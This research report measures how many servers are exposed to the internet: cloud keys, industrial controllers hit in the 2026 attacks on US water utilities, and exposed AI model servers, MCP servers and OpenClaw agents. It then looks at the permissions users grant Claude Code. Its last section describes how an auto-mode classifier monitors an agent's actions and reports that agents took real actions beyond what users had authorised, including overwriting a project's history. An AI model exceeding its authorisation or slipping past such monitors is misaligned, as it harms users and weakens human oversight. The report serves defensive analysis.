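Multiplying the 30% of users with old keys by the 45% of organisations with no data perimeter does not show how many old keys would work from anywhere, because one figure is a share of users and the other a share of organisations. Organisations that neglect one precaution may be more likely to neglect the other, too.

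Datadog's customers may not be typical either. A company that pays for monitoring might manage its keys better than most, or it might have a larger and older cloud account with more forgotten keys. The customers also change from year to year, which alone could shift the rates by a few points.

### Industrial controllers on the public internet

A *programmable logic controller* is a small, rugged computer that runs equipment such as pumps, valves and motors. Engineers connect to it to read its status or change its program. Many of the protocols for doing this have weak authentication or none, because their designers expected them to run on private networks. If a controller is exposed to the internet, a stranger can therefore often read its settings, and sometimes change them, without logging in.

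Censys (2024) counted more than 145,000 exposed industrial services worldwide, including over 48,000 in the United States. Most were on mobile networks or ordinary home and business internet connections. Censys noted that many industrial sites are remote and may have no wired connection.

Some of those services were probably decoys, known as honeypots. In *All that Glitters is not Gold*, Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025) analysed raw Censys data on 17 industrial protocols, counting a system only if it completed a proper exchange in one of them. They found about 150,000 addresses in 175 countries and checked them for signs of honeypots, such as an implausible number of open ports or a location at a web-hosting company. About 15% of the addresses looked like honeypots in April 2024, and 25% in January 2025, which would leave roughly 110,000 to 130,000 real systems. These shares are uncertain,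 because they had only low confidence in about a third of the honeypots they identified. An earlier study that they cite found 1,174 honeypots alongside 100,766 devices, or about 1%.

None of these figures is a base rate, because nobody knows how many industrial controllers exist. The same is true of a more recent count by the security company Forescout, which searched Shodan on 3 August 2026 and found 4,407 exposed controllers made by Rockwell Automation, a large US manufacturer. Of these, 65% were in the United States, and more than 70% of the US controllers were on mobile networks.

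Forescout also found, using Shodan's past results, that the number of exposed controllers fell by 47%, from a high of 7,814 in March 2020 to a low of 4,169 in June 2026. That is an average fall of just under 10% a year, even though Rockwell had warned customers since at least 2018 not to expose controllers. The 47% compares the highest count with the lowest, and by August the count was already 6% above the low. It is also net of newly connected controllers, so it is not a remediation rate.

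Other counts of the same controllers differ widely. Cheek (2026) compared several for the security company Flare in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*. Censys had reported 2,945 exposed Rockwell hosts in the United States on 30 July, while Flare's search of Shodan returned 1,610. Cheek attributes the gap mainly to differences in what the two search engines cover and how they label devices. But Forescout searched Shodan with a different term at about the same time and found 2,844 US controllers, so the choice of term probably accounts for much of the gap.

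Sites with several devices often get adjacent addresses from their mobile carrier, so Cheek grouped adjacent addresses, which reduced a sample of 434 US hosts to 285 groups. About a third of the hosts in the Censys data were mobile modems with a controller behind them. Some hosts were decoys, including 42 with the same made-up serial number.

Many of the controllers were also online only some of the time, apparently because their mobile connections dropped and returned. Flare found 1,512 at a single point in time, after removing decoys, but 2,810 over a month. Changes of address explain little of the difference, because almost no serial number appeared at more than one address. An operator who checks once and finds nothing may have checked while the modem was offline. Cheek estimates, with moderate confidence, that between 1,600 and 2,100 separate US installations are reachable at any moment.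 His sample was not random, and his method can merge neighbouring customers or split one large site, so the range is approximate.

### The 2026 attacks on US water utilities

In late July 2026, attackers began taking over controllers at US water utilities. The FBI and EPA notice *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reported incidents in at least seven states since 27 July. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* says press reports in August raised the number to at least 12. Minnesota alone reported attacks on more than 30 water systems. In the city of Braham, attackers shut down the water plant's controls. In Plymouth, the affected equipment included two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, all connected through mobile networks.

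The attackers reached controllers over the internet, changed their network addresses and set new passwords, so operators could no longer monitor or control their equipment. The FBI and EPA describe the attackers as "turning on and setting passwords", which suggests some controllers had no password before. Utilities reported flooding and a loss of water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. Forescout noted the attackers could have caused all the publicly reported effects without exploiting a software bug.

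In August the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps protect essential services, said that it had observed malicious activity against more than 100 exposed water systems in July. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) calls these utilities in its headline. But CISA's statement, quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*, refers to "internet-exposed systems", and one utility can have several. SecureWorld also reports CISA's view that none of the attacks caused significant disruption, although CISA (2026) said in an alert on 30 July that they had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

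CISA's figure covers water systems with any make of controller, while the scans by Forescout and Flare cover Rockwell controllers in every industry, so these numbers don't give the chance that an exposed controller will be attacked.

Less than three years earlier, CISA (2023) had warned utilities that CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, was using default passwords to break into exposed controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics. The group compromised at least 75 devices, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI, CISA and other agencies. That advisory, published in April and updated five days before the July attacks began, warned of a new Iranian-affiliated campaign against controllers from several manufacturers. Forescout found no confirmed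 link between that campaign and the July attacks. Its researcher Sai Molige told CyberScoop that the evidence pointed to opportunistic mass scanning (*Despite federal warnings, thousands of U.S. industrial controllers used in water systems*).

ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 on how the attack group CyberAv3ngers spent a year and a half preparing to tamper with industrial controllers. Because the controllers were reachable from the internet, the group could get in without an unknown software flaw. Udinmwen's *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* (2026) reports that hundreds of water controllers were still exposed at the end of November 2026.

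### The older figures side by side

Percentages in this table with different populations are not comparable, even when the faults are similar.

| Source and date of data | Population | Fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid7, January 2017 | About 56,000 MongoDB servers on the internet | Held to ransom and still open | 50% |
| Rapid7, January 2017 | About 18,000 Elasticsearch servers on the internet | Held to ransom and still open | 58% |
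| Rapid7, January 2017 | About 4,500 CouchDB servers on the internet | Held to ransom and still open | 10% |
| *NoSQL Breakdown*, October 2019 to March 2020 | 67.7 million addresses at cloud providers | Misconfigured NoSQL database | 0.018% of addresses |
| Datadog, September 2026 | AWS users with an active key | Key over three years old | 30% |
| Datadog, September 2026 | Google Cloud service accounts with an active key | Key over three years old | 29% |
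| Datadog, September 2026 | Entra applications with an active key | Key over three years old | 13% |
| Datadog, September 2026 | Organisations on AWS | No data perimeter | 45% |
| Mladenov and colleagues, April 2024 and January 2025 | Industrial systems worldwide, total unknown | Exposed | No rate; about 150,000 addresses, 15% to 25% of them likely decoys |
| Forescout, August 2026 | Rockwell controllers worldwide, total unknown | Exposed | No rate; 4,407 devices |

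### Whether operators of high-stakes systems do better

The 2026 attacks show that high stakes do not always prevent exposure. It is much harder to establish whether water utilities expose their systems less often than developers trying out a database, because scans don't detect utilities that keep their controllers on a private network.

Some figures can't show how often systems are exposed because they don't include the total number in use. Censys reported in 2024 that 34% of the exposed control panels of one brand, C-More, belonged to water and wastewater systems. Water utilities would be exposing their panels at the same rate as other owners if they own about a third of all C-More panels, and at a lower rate if they own two thirds. Flare's *427 or 4 Devices* found only 26 exposed industrial controllers in the United Kingdom, compared with 383 exposed systems for building automation and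 access. Controllers may be better protected, or there may be fewer of them.

Researchers can't easily sort the exposed systems by operator. Flare could link only 11 of 564 British hosts, or 2%, to a named organisation. A controller on a mobile network usually appears under the carrier's name, and its apparent location is often a carrier's facility in another city. A fair comparison would need a full list of the controllers each operator owns, and many operators don't have one.

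One reason is that outside contractors created much of the exposure and utilities never recorded it, according to *Why Every Published Count of Exposed Rockwell PLCs Differs* (2026), a note from WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing body. CISA warned that attackers were targeting water utilities of all sizes, and that even those with mature security processes might have undocumented modems. The FBI and EPA added that contractors often give several customers similar network set-ups, so an attacker who finds a weakness at one utility may be able to use it at others. A well-run utility can therefore have the same fault as a badly run one if both hired the same contractor. Exposed controllers are also not independent cases, and a few contractors may account for many of them.

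Companies that use AWS often have many accounts, with one management account that controls the rest. Ordinary servers do not belong in the management account, because an attacker who compromises one of them may be able to take over the whole organisation. Datadog found that 14% of organisations ran servers there in 2026, up from 9% in 2025. These organisations could have run them in another existing or new account.

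## Exposed AI model servers, tool servers and personal agents

As with industrial controllers, researchers can count the AI systems that respond to a scan, but they don't know how many exist. The scans cover model servers such as Ollama, tool servers (here meaning MCP servers), and personal agents such as OpenClaw. A stranger who finds an open model server can usually use the owner's computing power. An open tool server or agent may also give access to the owner's files and accounts.

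Censys made the broadest count. It found nearly 268,000 systems running 44 AI-related products in July 2026, up from roughly 164,000 in October 2025, according to *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026). An earlier preview from Censys (2026) gave higher totals for both July (294,000) and October (about 183,000), but a similar growth rate.

Much of the rise comes from OpenClaw, which was released after the first count. Censys later found more than 54,000 OpenClaw control panels. If that figure also dates from July, they make up about half of the 104,000 additional systems.

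The most common product was n8n, which automates tasks by linking AI models to other services. Censys found nearly 114,000 installations, about 77,000 of which ran a version with a recently disclosed critical flaw. These counts don't measure how many installations allowed access without a login. Sabin notes that the findings don't establish whether any of these systems could be exploited.

### Model servers

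Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems, for 15 programs that people use to run language models or build software around them. On 20 April 2025 they found 320,102 services, nearly half of them running Ollama. They then sent requests without credentials to a sample of the services for 13 of the programs. The table shows the seven most common of those 13 programs.

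| Program | Services found | Services sampled | Answered without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 384 | 80% |
| Open WebUI (chat page for Ollama and other models) | 37,242 | 381 | 0.5% |
| Jan (chat program) | 28,445 | 380 | 1.3% |
| NextChat (chat page) | 25,883 | 379 | 0.3% |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 379 | 14% |
| ComfyUI (image generation) | 15,219 | 375 | 11% |
| Gradio (web demonstrations) | 9,729 | 370 | 16% |

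Weighting each program's rate by the number of services found gives an overall rate of about 43% for the 13 programs. This mostly reflects Ollama, which accounts for 94% of the services that answered in this calculation. The rate for the other 12 programs together is only about 5%, so it would be misleading to say that 43% of AI servers are open.

A server that answers a stranger's request may still not let them do anything useful. The Jupyter servers that answered gave out their version number, but none of the requests to open files or start a session succeeded. The 14% is therefore not comparable with the 3.3% of Jupyter servers that Karl and colleagues found open to code from strangers in 2021. Of the sampled Ollama servers, 75% listed their models but only 57% responded to a request to generate text, so 57% is a better estimate of how many a stranger could use.

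Hou and colleagues also counted services rather than machines. In one case, 6,206 services shared one domain name and two IP addresses. The researchers attribute such clusters to automated hosting, though decoys can produce a similar pattern.

For *Ollama Drama* (2025), Censys tested Ollama servers in September 2025. It started with 21,100 hosts found on one day, more than half of them on a single Amazon network. Over 70% of the hosts on that network appeared to run 49 or more services each, whereas no Ollama host at Hetzner, a German hosting company, ran more than 26. Censys judged that many of the Amazon hosts were decoys and removed every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600. It then asked the model on each remaining host about its purpose and its instructions. About 1,500 hosts, or roughly 15%, answered at least one of the two questions.

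Several things could explain the gap between 57% and 15%. A slow machine might not have finished its reply to Censys in time, and a server with no model installed could not have replied. Hou and colleagues' sample may also have included decoys set up to respond. Neither study shows that the servers that didn't reply required a login, and some may still let strangers delete their models.

In January 2026, *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and Censys, reported a much larger number: 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. This was a running total over 293 days, and the researchers saw 36% of the hosts only once. Many hosts were on home internet connections, where addresses change, so the total may include the same computer several times. A core of about 23,000 hosts produced most of the activity. The project recorded 7.23 million observations, or about 24,700 a day, so it saw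 at most that many different hosts on an average day.

SentinelLABS also found that more than 48% of the hosts advertised "tool-calling", meaning they offered a model suitable for an agent. It describes these hosts as set up to run code and reach other systems, which goes further than the evidence. Ollama needs another program to connect its models to tools, and a scan of Ollama alone can't show how many hosts had tools connected.

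Later counts exaggerate growth. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack repeated a Shodan search that the security group Cisco Talos had run in September 2025. The result rose from 1,139 hosts to more than 25,000 in April 2026. insecurestack accepts that Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama but argues that this can't explain a 22-fold increase. However, Censys found 21,100 hosts in September 2025, so Shodan must have been missing most of them. Compared with the Censys count, 25,000 is an increase of about 20% with decoys included, or about 140% if they are removed from the earlier count only.

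Exposure probably did not collapse between April 2025, when Hou and colleagues found 155,423 Ollama services, and September. A search engine can list systems that have since gone offline, and the two teams used different engines and counting rules. Censys also found that over a quarter of Ollama servers did not use the program's usual port, so the FOFA search, which relied partly on usual ports, may have missed many of them.

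### Whether Ollama is public by default

Ollama doesn't require a login for requests sent directly to the server, so its main protection is the network address it listens on. According to SentinelLABS, Ollama by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but an owner can expose it by changing one setting. Hou and colleagues, however, state that Ollama is public by default.

Container installations may explain the disagreement. A forum post, tianpan.co's *175,000 Ollama Servers Are Exposed to the Public Internet*, states that Ollama listens on every address when it runs in Docker. As with OpenClaw, that alone doesn't put it on the internet, but a deployer can expose the server without changing Ollama's address setting by forwarding a port into the container, perhaps only to use Ollama from another program on the same computer.

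Some exposed servers result from an override, and others may result from a container's default combined with a forwarded port. None of the scans separates these cases, and nobody has measured how common each is.

### How many tool servers require a login

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of how many MCP servers are open. The team collected 28,715 candidates from FOFA and Shodan and sent each one the message that starts an MCP connection, and 7,973 gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found only one that was not an MCP server.

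Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without a login. Another 2,312 (29%) required a fixed key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. The search didn't depend on whether a server required a login, so 40.55% is a meaningful rate of open access among MCP servers that these two search engines can find.

Padilla found that 91.8% of 414 tested servers had no OAuth login, but some of these may have been protected by a fixed key. In the larger study, about 70% of servers had no OAuth login, and a fixed key protected roughly two in five of those. If the same proportion applied to Padilla's servers, about 54% of all the servers tested would have been open to anyone. This estimate is rough because the two studies found their servers in different ways.

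Duplicates may distort the 40.55%. Zhou and colleagues counted each combination of address and port once, but when they examined 1,118 of the servers with OAuth more closely, they discarded 387 as duplicates.

### Flaws in servers that do require a login

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well the OAuth logins on MCP servers worked. They found 325 flaws across the 119 servers they could test, with at least one on every server. Those 119 were about 5% of the servers with OAuth, and the researchers didn't choose them at random, so the other servers' logins may not all be flawed.

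The researchers began with the 1,118 servers that advertised *dynamic client registration*, a feature that lets a new program register with the login system without an administrator's help. They then removed duplicates, servers that failed to connect, and 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may well have been the best protected. The most common faults, which affected 96.6% of the servers tested, were in dynamic client registration itself, which fewer than half of the servers with OAuth advertised.

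Exploiting these faults also typically requires a user to act, whereas an attacker can get into an open server without a victim clicking anything. In a typical case, the login system accepts a return address that the attacker has registered. If the attacker then persuades a user to follow a link and approve the connection, the system sends the approval code to the attacker. Some of the other flaws were milder, such as a consent page that didn't show where the code would go. The tests show that having a login doesn't guarantee that it works properly, and a survey that only checks for a login would pass all 119.

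### Samples that contain only open servers

Two other surveys are less useful for estimating a rate because their methods selected servers that respond to anyone. Knostic, a security company, found 1,862 MCP servers through Shodan in 2025. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports that the company checked 119 of them by hand (not the 119 servers in the OAuth tests) and that all of them listed their tools without a login. Knostic had searched for servers that replied to an initial message without credentials, so it would have found few that required a login. Its result therefore can't show that all MCP servers were open.

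Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* has a similar limit. By 28 April 2026 the company had found 12,520 services on 8,758 addresses, and it notes that its scanner could not have listed their tools if they had enforced OAuth. The count was over 21,000 by 6 May, but Censys had only started scanning for MCP servers on 24 April, so most of the increase probably came from the scanner covering more of the internet rather than from new deployments.

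Many of the services were also copies, with 42.6% offering exactly the same set of tools as at least one other service. A single address hosted 177. Of the 322 servers that Censys placed under "Civic & Government", 319 belong to one family, in which each server is named after a local area in the style of a civic information service. A single deployer may be responsible for all 319.

### Public tools and private data

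Some of these servers are public on purpose. Censys sorted them by the names of their tools to find out what they were for. The table shows some of the groups as a share of all 12,520 services, and a service can be in more than one group.

| What the tools appear to do | Services | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Query databases | 1,056 | 8.4% |
| Run commands or control the computer | 687 | 5.5% |
| Store an agent's memory | 642 | 5.1% |
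| Supply market data or trade | 411 | 3.3% |
| Collect news | 388 | 3.1% |
| Connect to business platforms such as Slack or Salesforce | 166 | 1.3% |
| Handle email and notifications | 145 | 1.2% |
| Manage customer records | 43 | 0.3% |
| Process payments | 9 | 0.07% |

News servers and most market-data servers offer information that is already public, but few owners would knowingly let strangers run commands or read their email. Database tools are harder to judge by name, since the data could be a public catalogue or a company's accounts.

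Censys listed the tools' names but never ran the tools, so the list doesn't show that they work. It warns that many may be unfinished tests or may require a separate key to use. One server appeared to be a company's live system and offered what looked like database settings and keys, but Censys found the same kind of data on 18 hosts and concluded that the server was most likely a decoy.

Padilla sent test inputs to tools and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities among the 414 servers, so at most one server in six had one. Padilla also reports 687 tools that can run commands without access controls. Censys gives the same number for services that control a computer, so the two counts may not be independent.

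The best evidence about private data comes from Zhou and colleagues, who examined a random selection of the 3,233 open servers in their study. Most of the selected servers were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal system for managing customers, which its owner had mistakenly left without a login. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The researchers don't report how many servers they examined, so their study can't show how common such exposures are.

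The share of MCP servers that are both open and sensitive is therefore likely to be well below 40%, but no study has measured it. Stored credentials make it especially hard to measure, because an outsider usually can't tell whether a server holds any without using its tools, which may mean reading someone's messages.

### Counts of OpenClaw

The number of reachable OpenClaw installations rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, which gives the latter count for 31 January 2026. *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, by Cruz at the security ratings company Bitsight, reported more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February.

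In February another ratings company, SecurityScorecard, found 40,214 installations on 28,663 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. On 12 February Constantinescu (2026) put SecurityScorecard's count at more than 135,000 in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. Penligent, which sells security tools, cites a later claim that the count on SecurityScorecard's live dashboard had passed 220,000.

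The estimates then moved further apart. *ASTELD* repeats reports of more than 500,000 installations in late March, but a search of Censys data on 31 March returned 63,070, according to CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026). Around June, a public tracker listed 605,904, according to fanweixiao's summary in *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*. The latest Censys figure, which Sabin reported in October, is more than 54,000.

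| Date in 2026 | Data from | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Over 30,000 |
| February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214, on 28,663 addresses |
| By 12 February | SecurityScorecard | Over 135,000 |
| Late March | Reports cited in *ASTELD* | Over 500,000 |
| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 |
| Around June | Public tracker | 605,904 |
| Reported in October | Censys | Over 54,000 |

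### Why the OpenClaw counts differ

Some of the early differences reflect real growth, but growth can't explain why two counts from the end of March differ eightfold. The researchers counted different things. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 installations shared 28,663 addresses, so counting addresses would have given a figure 29% lower. Bitsight counted every installation that appeared at any point in a 13-day period, while Censys's January figure was for a single day. A tracker that keeps old entries will keep growing even if installations go offline as fast as new ones appear. That might explain totals above 500,000, but neither *ASTELD* nor the summary of the tracker explains how they were calculated.

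Recognising the software was difficult too, because its name changed twice within days. In January, Censys searched control page titles for the two older names, so it would have missed any page already titled "OpenClaw". The March search used a product label that Censys assigns from several features of a server's response, but it covered only OpenClaw's usual ports, so it would have missed an installation behind a proxy on an ordinary web port. CyberDesserts adds that a search that relies on servers to identify their own software can return a small fraction of what a broader method finds on the same day.

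The figure of 135,000 was more than triple the counts published earlier the same day, probably because SecurityScorecard's scanner was still finding systems that had been online for some time, as Censys's scanner did with MCP servers in its first two weeks. Constantinescu calls the increase "a sharp jump" and takes it as a sign of alarming growth, but it is hard to believe that the number of installations grew that much in a day.

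### Whether OpenClaw exposure fell after February

Most of the fall in exposure that CyberDesserts reports could be due to a difference between two companies' counts. CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks, from SecurityScorecard's figure of 135,000 in February to Censys's figure of 63,070 on 31 March. It considers the two companies' methods similar enough to compare, and suggests that warnings and safer configurations caused the fall. But when both companies published figures around the start of February, SecurityScorecard's was already almost twice as high.

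Counts from Censys alone give little support to the claim that exposure halved. They nearly tripled between 31 January and 31 March, from 21,639 to 63,070, and the later figure of more than 54,000 is at most 14% below that. This series is also imperfect, because Censys changed its method of recognising OpenClaw between the first two counts and may have changed it again for the third. Exposure could also have peaked in mid-February and fallen by the end of March, since there is no comparable Censys count between those dates. On this evidence, exposure rose steeply early in the year and may have declined a little after March.

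A falling count may not mean that owners have made their agents safe. CyberDesserts points out that an owner who closes the public port disappears from the scan while the agent keeps all its permissions. Many of the computers in the March data also ran other reachable services. Most accepted remote logins, about half ran a web server, and thousands ran a database, though the scan couldn't show whether the databases held anything of value.

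### A login page is not an open agent

The counts of OpenClaw include every control page that a scanner could reach and recognise. Most of the pages that Censys found in January required a token before a visitor could see or do anything, but neither Censys nor the later counts give the exact share. Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of unprotected pages in January, but the search was cursory, so that number can't be divided by the Censys total to work out the share that was unprotected.

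Some published shares look like the missing figure but measure something else. SecurityScorecard classed 63% of the installations it observed as vulnerable, and 12,812 as open to attacks that let a stranger run code. These figures refer mainly to flaws in old versions of the software. The 12,812 are 32% of the installations or 45% of the addresses, so the 63% must use a wider definition of "vulnerable". Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* uses "vulnerable" in its headline for every exposed installation, though the article gives the same 12,812.

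A reachable login page still carries some risk, because attackers can try stolen tokens there and a future flaw might let them bypass the login.

### Installations that nobody has counted

These studies found tens of thousands of reachable hosts or services in each of the three groups, and a large share of the reachable Ollama and MCP servers answer requests without requiring a login. The studies give no good estimate of how often people who install these programs expose them, because nobody knows how many installations there are.

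Scans probably miss many installations. They can't find MCP servers that run on the same machine as their agent, or copies of Ollama and OpenClaw that accept only local connections. Some owners reach OpenClaw through a private tunnel, and Censys found no authoritative figures on how many use the tunnels offered by Cloudflare, a large network company.

Even a reliably measured rise in exposure is ambiguous without the total number of installations. Censys's count of exposed OpenClaw instances nearly tripled in two months. Suppose total installations grew from 200,000 to 2 million in that time. The exposed share would then have fallen from about 11% to about 3%, which would mean that owners had become more careful on average, even though attackers had more targets. If installations had only doubled, the exposed share would have risen.

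## How much authority users give their agents

An agent that strangers cannot reach can still do damage with the permissions its user has given it. Internet scans do not detect those permissions, but the company that makes the agent can often record them and calculate the share of users who grant broad ones. Anthropic has published two sets of such figures for Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs *shell commands*, which are typed instructions to a computer.

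### Auto-approval among new and experienced users

Before August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user before editing a file or running most commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users who had run fewer than 50 sessions had these requests switched off completely in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had run about 750.

Part of the difference may come from the default. Everyone started with manual approval, and some people who wanted to give the agent more independence may have needed time to find the auto-approval setting. The people who reached 750 sessions may also have preferred auto-approval from the start. They were heavy users who averaged about five sessions a day, since the data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and the study appeared on 18 February 2026.

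Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in about 5% of turns, and more experienced people did so in about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but users also interrupt agents for reasons other than safety. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. And an interruption can come too late, because a user who sees the agent deleting a file may not be able to recover it.

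Watching an agent is also harder when it works for a long time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

### Permissions in June 2026

In August, Anthropic published more detailed figures in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The table shows the main ones.

| Population | What users did | Share |
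|---|---|---|
| Active command-line users, June 2026 | Created a rule that allows some shell commands without asking | 49.5% |
| Users | Bypassed permission checks, or chose "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions | Started with permission checks bypassed | 25% |
| Requests to approve a single action | Rejected the request | 3% |
| Plans presented for approval | Rejected the plan | 39% |

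The 62% combines very different decisions. One user may have turned off almost every check, while another only let Claude Code run a project's tests without asking. The 25% is a share of sessions, so if people who bypass the checks run more sessions than others, they make up less than a quarter of users.

Some of these decisions last longer than the user may expect. When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to every later session in the same code repository, according to Anthropic's documentation. The share of users with a rule for shell commands was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

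Anthropic takes the gap between 3% and 39% as a sign that many users approve single actions by reflex. But the company acknowledges that most of those actions are probably safe. People may also reject a plan because they dislike the design. The gap therefore suggests that users pay more attention to plans, but it doesn't show how many dangerous actions they approve.

### Why a rule for an interpreter allows almost everything

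An *interpreter* is a program that runs code written in a particular language, such as Python. The rule `Bash(python:*)` lets Claude Code run, without asking, any command that starts with "python". It restricts which interpreter runs but not what the code does, so the agent can write a Python program that deletes files, reads a stored password or sends data to a website, and then run it without asking.

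Blocking the usual delete command does not protect files from an agent that can run any Python code, because Python can delete files without that command. Unless a sandbox restricts the Python program, it can change anything the user's own account can change. A rule that allows only one exact command at least ties the permission to a known task.

Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow every shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters that are "essentially equivalent in practice". Its wording could mean shares of all active command-line users or only of those who had created a rule. If it means all active users, nearly everyone with a rule had given the agent almost unlimited use of the computer. If it means only those with a rule, about 24% of all active users had done so.

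Some rules look dangerous but aren't. UpGuard (2026), a security company, warned that 29% of the settings files it examined allowed `find`, a file-search program that can also delete files and start other programs. But even with a general rule allowing `find`, Claude Code in Manual mode still asks for approval when the agent uses it for those purposes. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) initially made the same mistake in *Scanning the Harness* and removed 62 findings after checking the documentation.

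### Permissions in public settings files

UpGuard collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from GitHub. Of these, 14.5% let the agent run any Python program, 14.4% let it run any JavaScript program through Node.js, and 2.6% let it open a shell and run anything. 22.2% let it delete files without asking, and 19.7% let it send code to a shared repository. Only 1.1% contained any rule forbidding an action.

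This survey is weak evidence about users in general. UpGuard sells security services, so it may have an interest in reporting risks. People normally keep these files off GitHub, so those who published them may be unusually careless. Each file also covers only one project, whereas Anthropic counted each user once, so someone who allows Python in one of ten projects would raise Anthropic's figure as much as someone who allows it in all ten.

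Kapner and colleagues found much lower rates in settings that developers share on purpose. They examined 2,660 public repositories that contained at least two kinds of agent component, such as reusable instructions and tool settings. Only 2.5% had settings that granted broad permission to run commands. The share was 12.6% among the 533 repositories with a settings file or a *hook*, a command that runs automatically at a set point in the agent's work. Including repositories that granted broad permissions through *skills*, which are packages of instructions for a particular task, raised the overall share to 6.2%.

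These rates are compatible with Anthropic's. Claude Code stores "don't ask again" choices in a local file that a team usually doesn't share, so a repository can look strict even when the people working on it have given their agents broad permissions. Kapner and colleagues also did not measure what any agent could do while running.

Researchers have found few explicit limits on agents' permissions in public configuration files, but the evidence is uncertain. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, found that fewer than 1% of 6,145 agent configuration files declared such limits, compared with 33% of the files that control GitHub Actions. Madatha considers this result only indicative, because the program that read the files was fragile and correctly identified just 31 cases.

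Many users write their restrictions as instructions to the model instead of enforced settings, often in a file called CLAUDE.md, whose contents Claude Code does not enforce. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used an automated classifier to check whether an enforced setting backed up each security instruction. The classifier found a match for 16.6% of the instructions, but only about 35% of its matches agreed with human labels in a sample of 180 items, so the true share is probably closer to 6%. Some instructions, such as "never commit secrets", have no matching permission rule because those rules don't inspect file contents.

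### How a classifier replaced the user's approval

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, in which a second language model, called the classifier, takes the user's place in reviewing the agent's actions. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through a cloud provider at first had to switch it on. By 12 November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

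Claude Code still starts in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and in runs without a user present. In those runs, it refuses any action that needs approval unless the deployer has provided a way to approve it. People who had already chosen another starting mode keep it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether to switch. The change therefore did not automatically stop people from starting sessions with all checks bypassed.

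Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the first version of auto mode. Claude Code runs read-only actions immediately, along with edits inside the project folder, which the user can normally undo. Narrow permission rules still apply, but Claude Code suspends rules that allow any command or any program in an interpreter. It sends all other actions to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, and Anthropic set it to block when in doubt. The second runs only if the first flags an action, and it reasons about the action before deciding whether to block it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. This makes it harder for a persuasive explanation or a hidden instruction to affect the decision. A separate check scans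 what the agent reads for hidden instructions and adds a warning if it finds any.

If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### What the tests of auto mode found

Anthropic tested the first version on three sets of actions, and published further results when it changed the default.

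| Test | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by employees' agents | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what employees had authorised | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands, August results | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety testing company, August results | Number not published | Missed 7%, down from 12% before improvements |

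The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real mistakes by agents, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

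### The case for automated review

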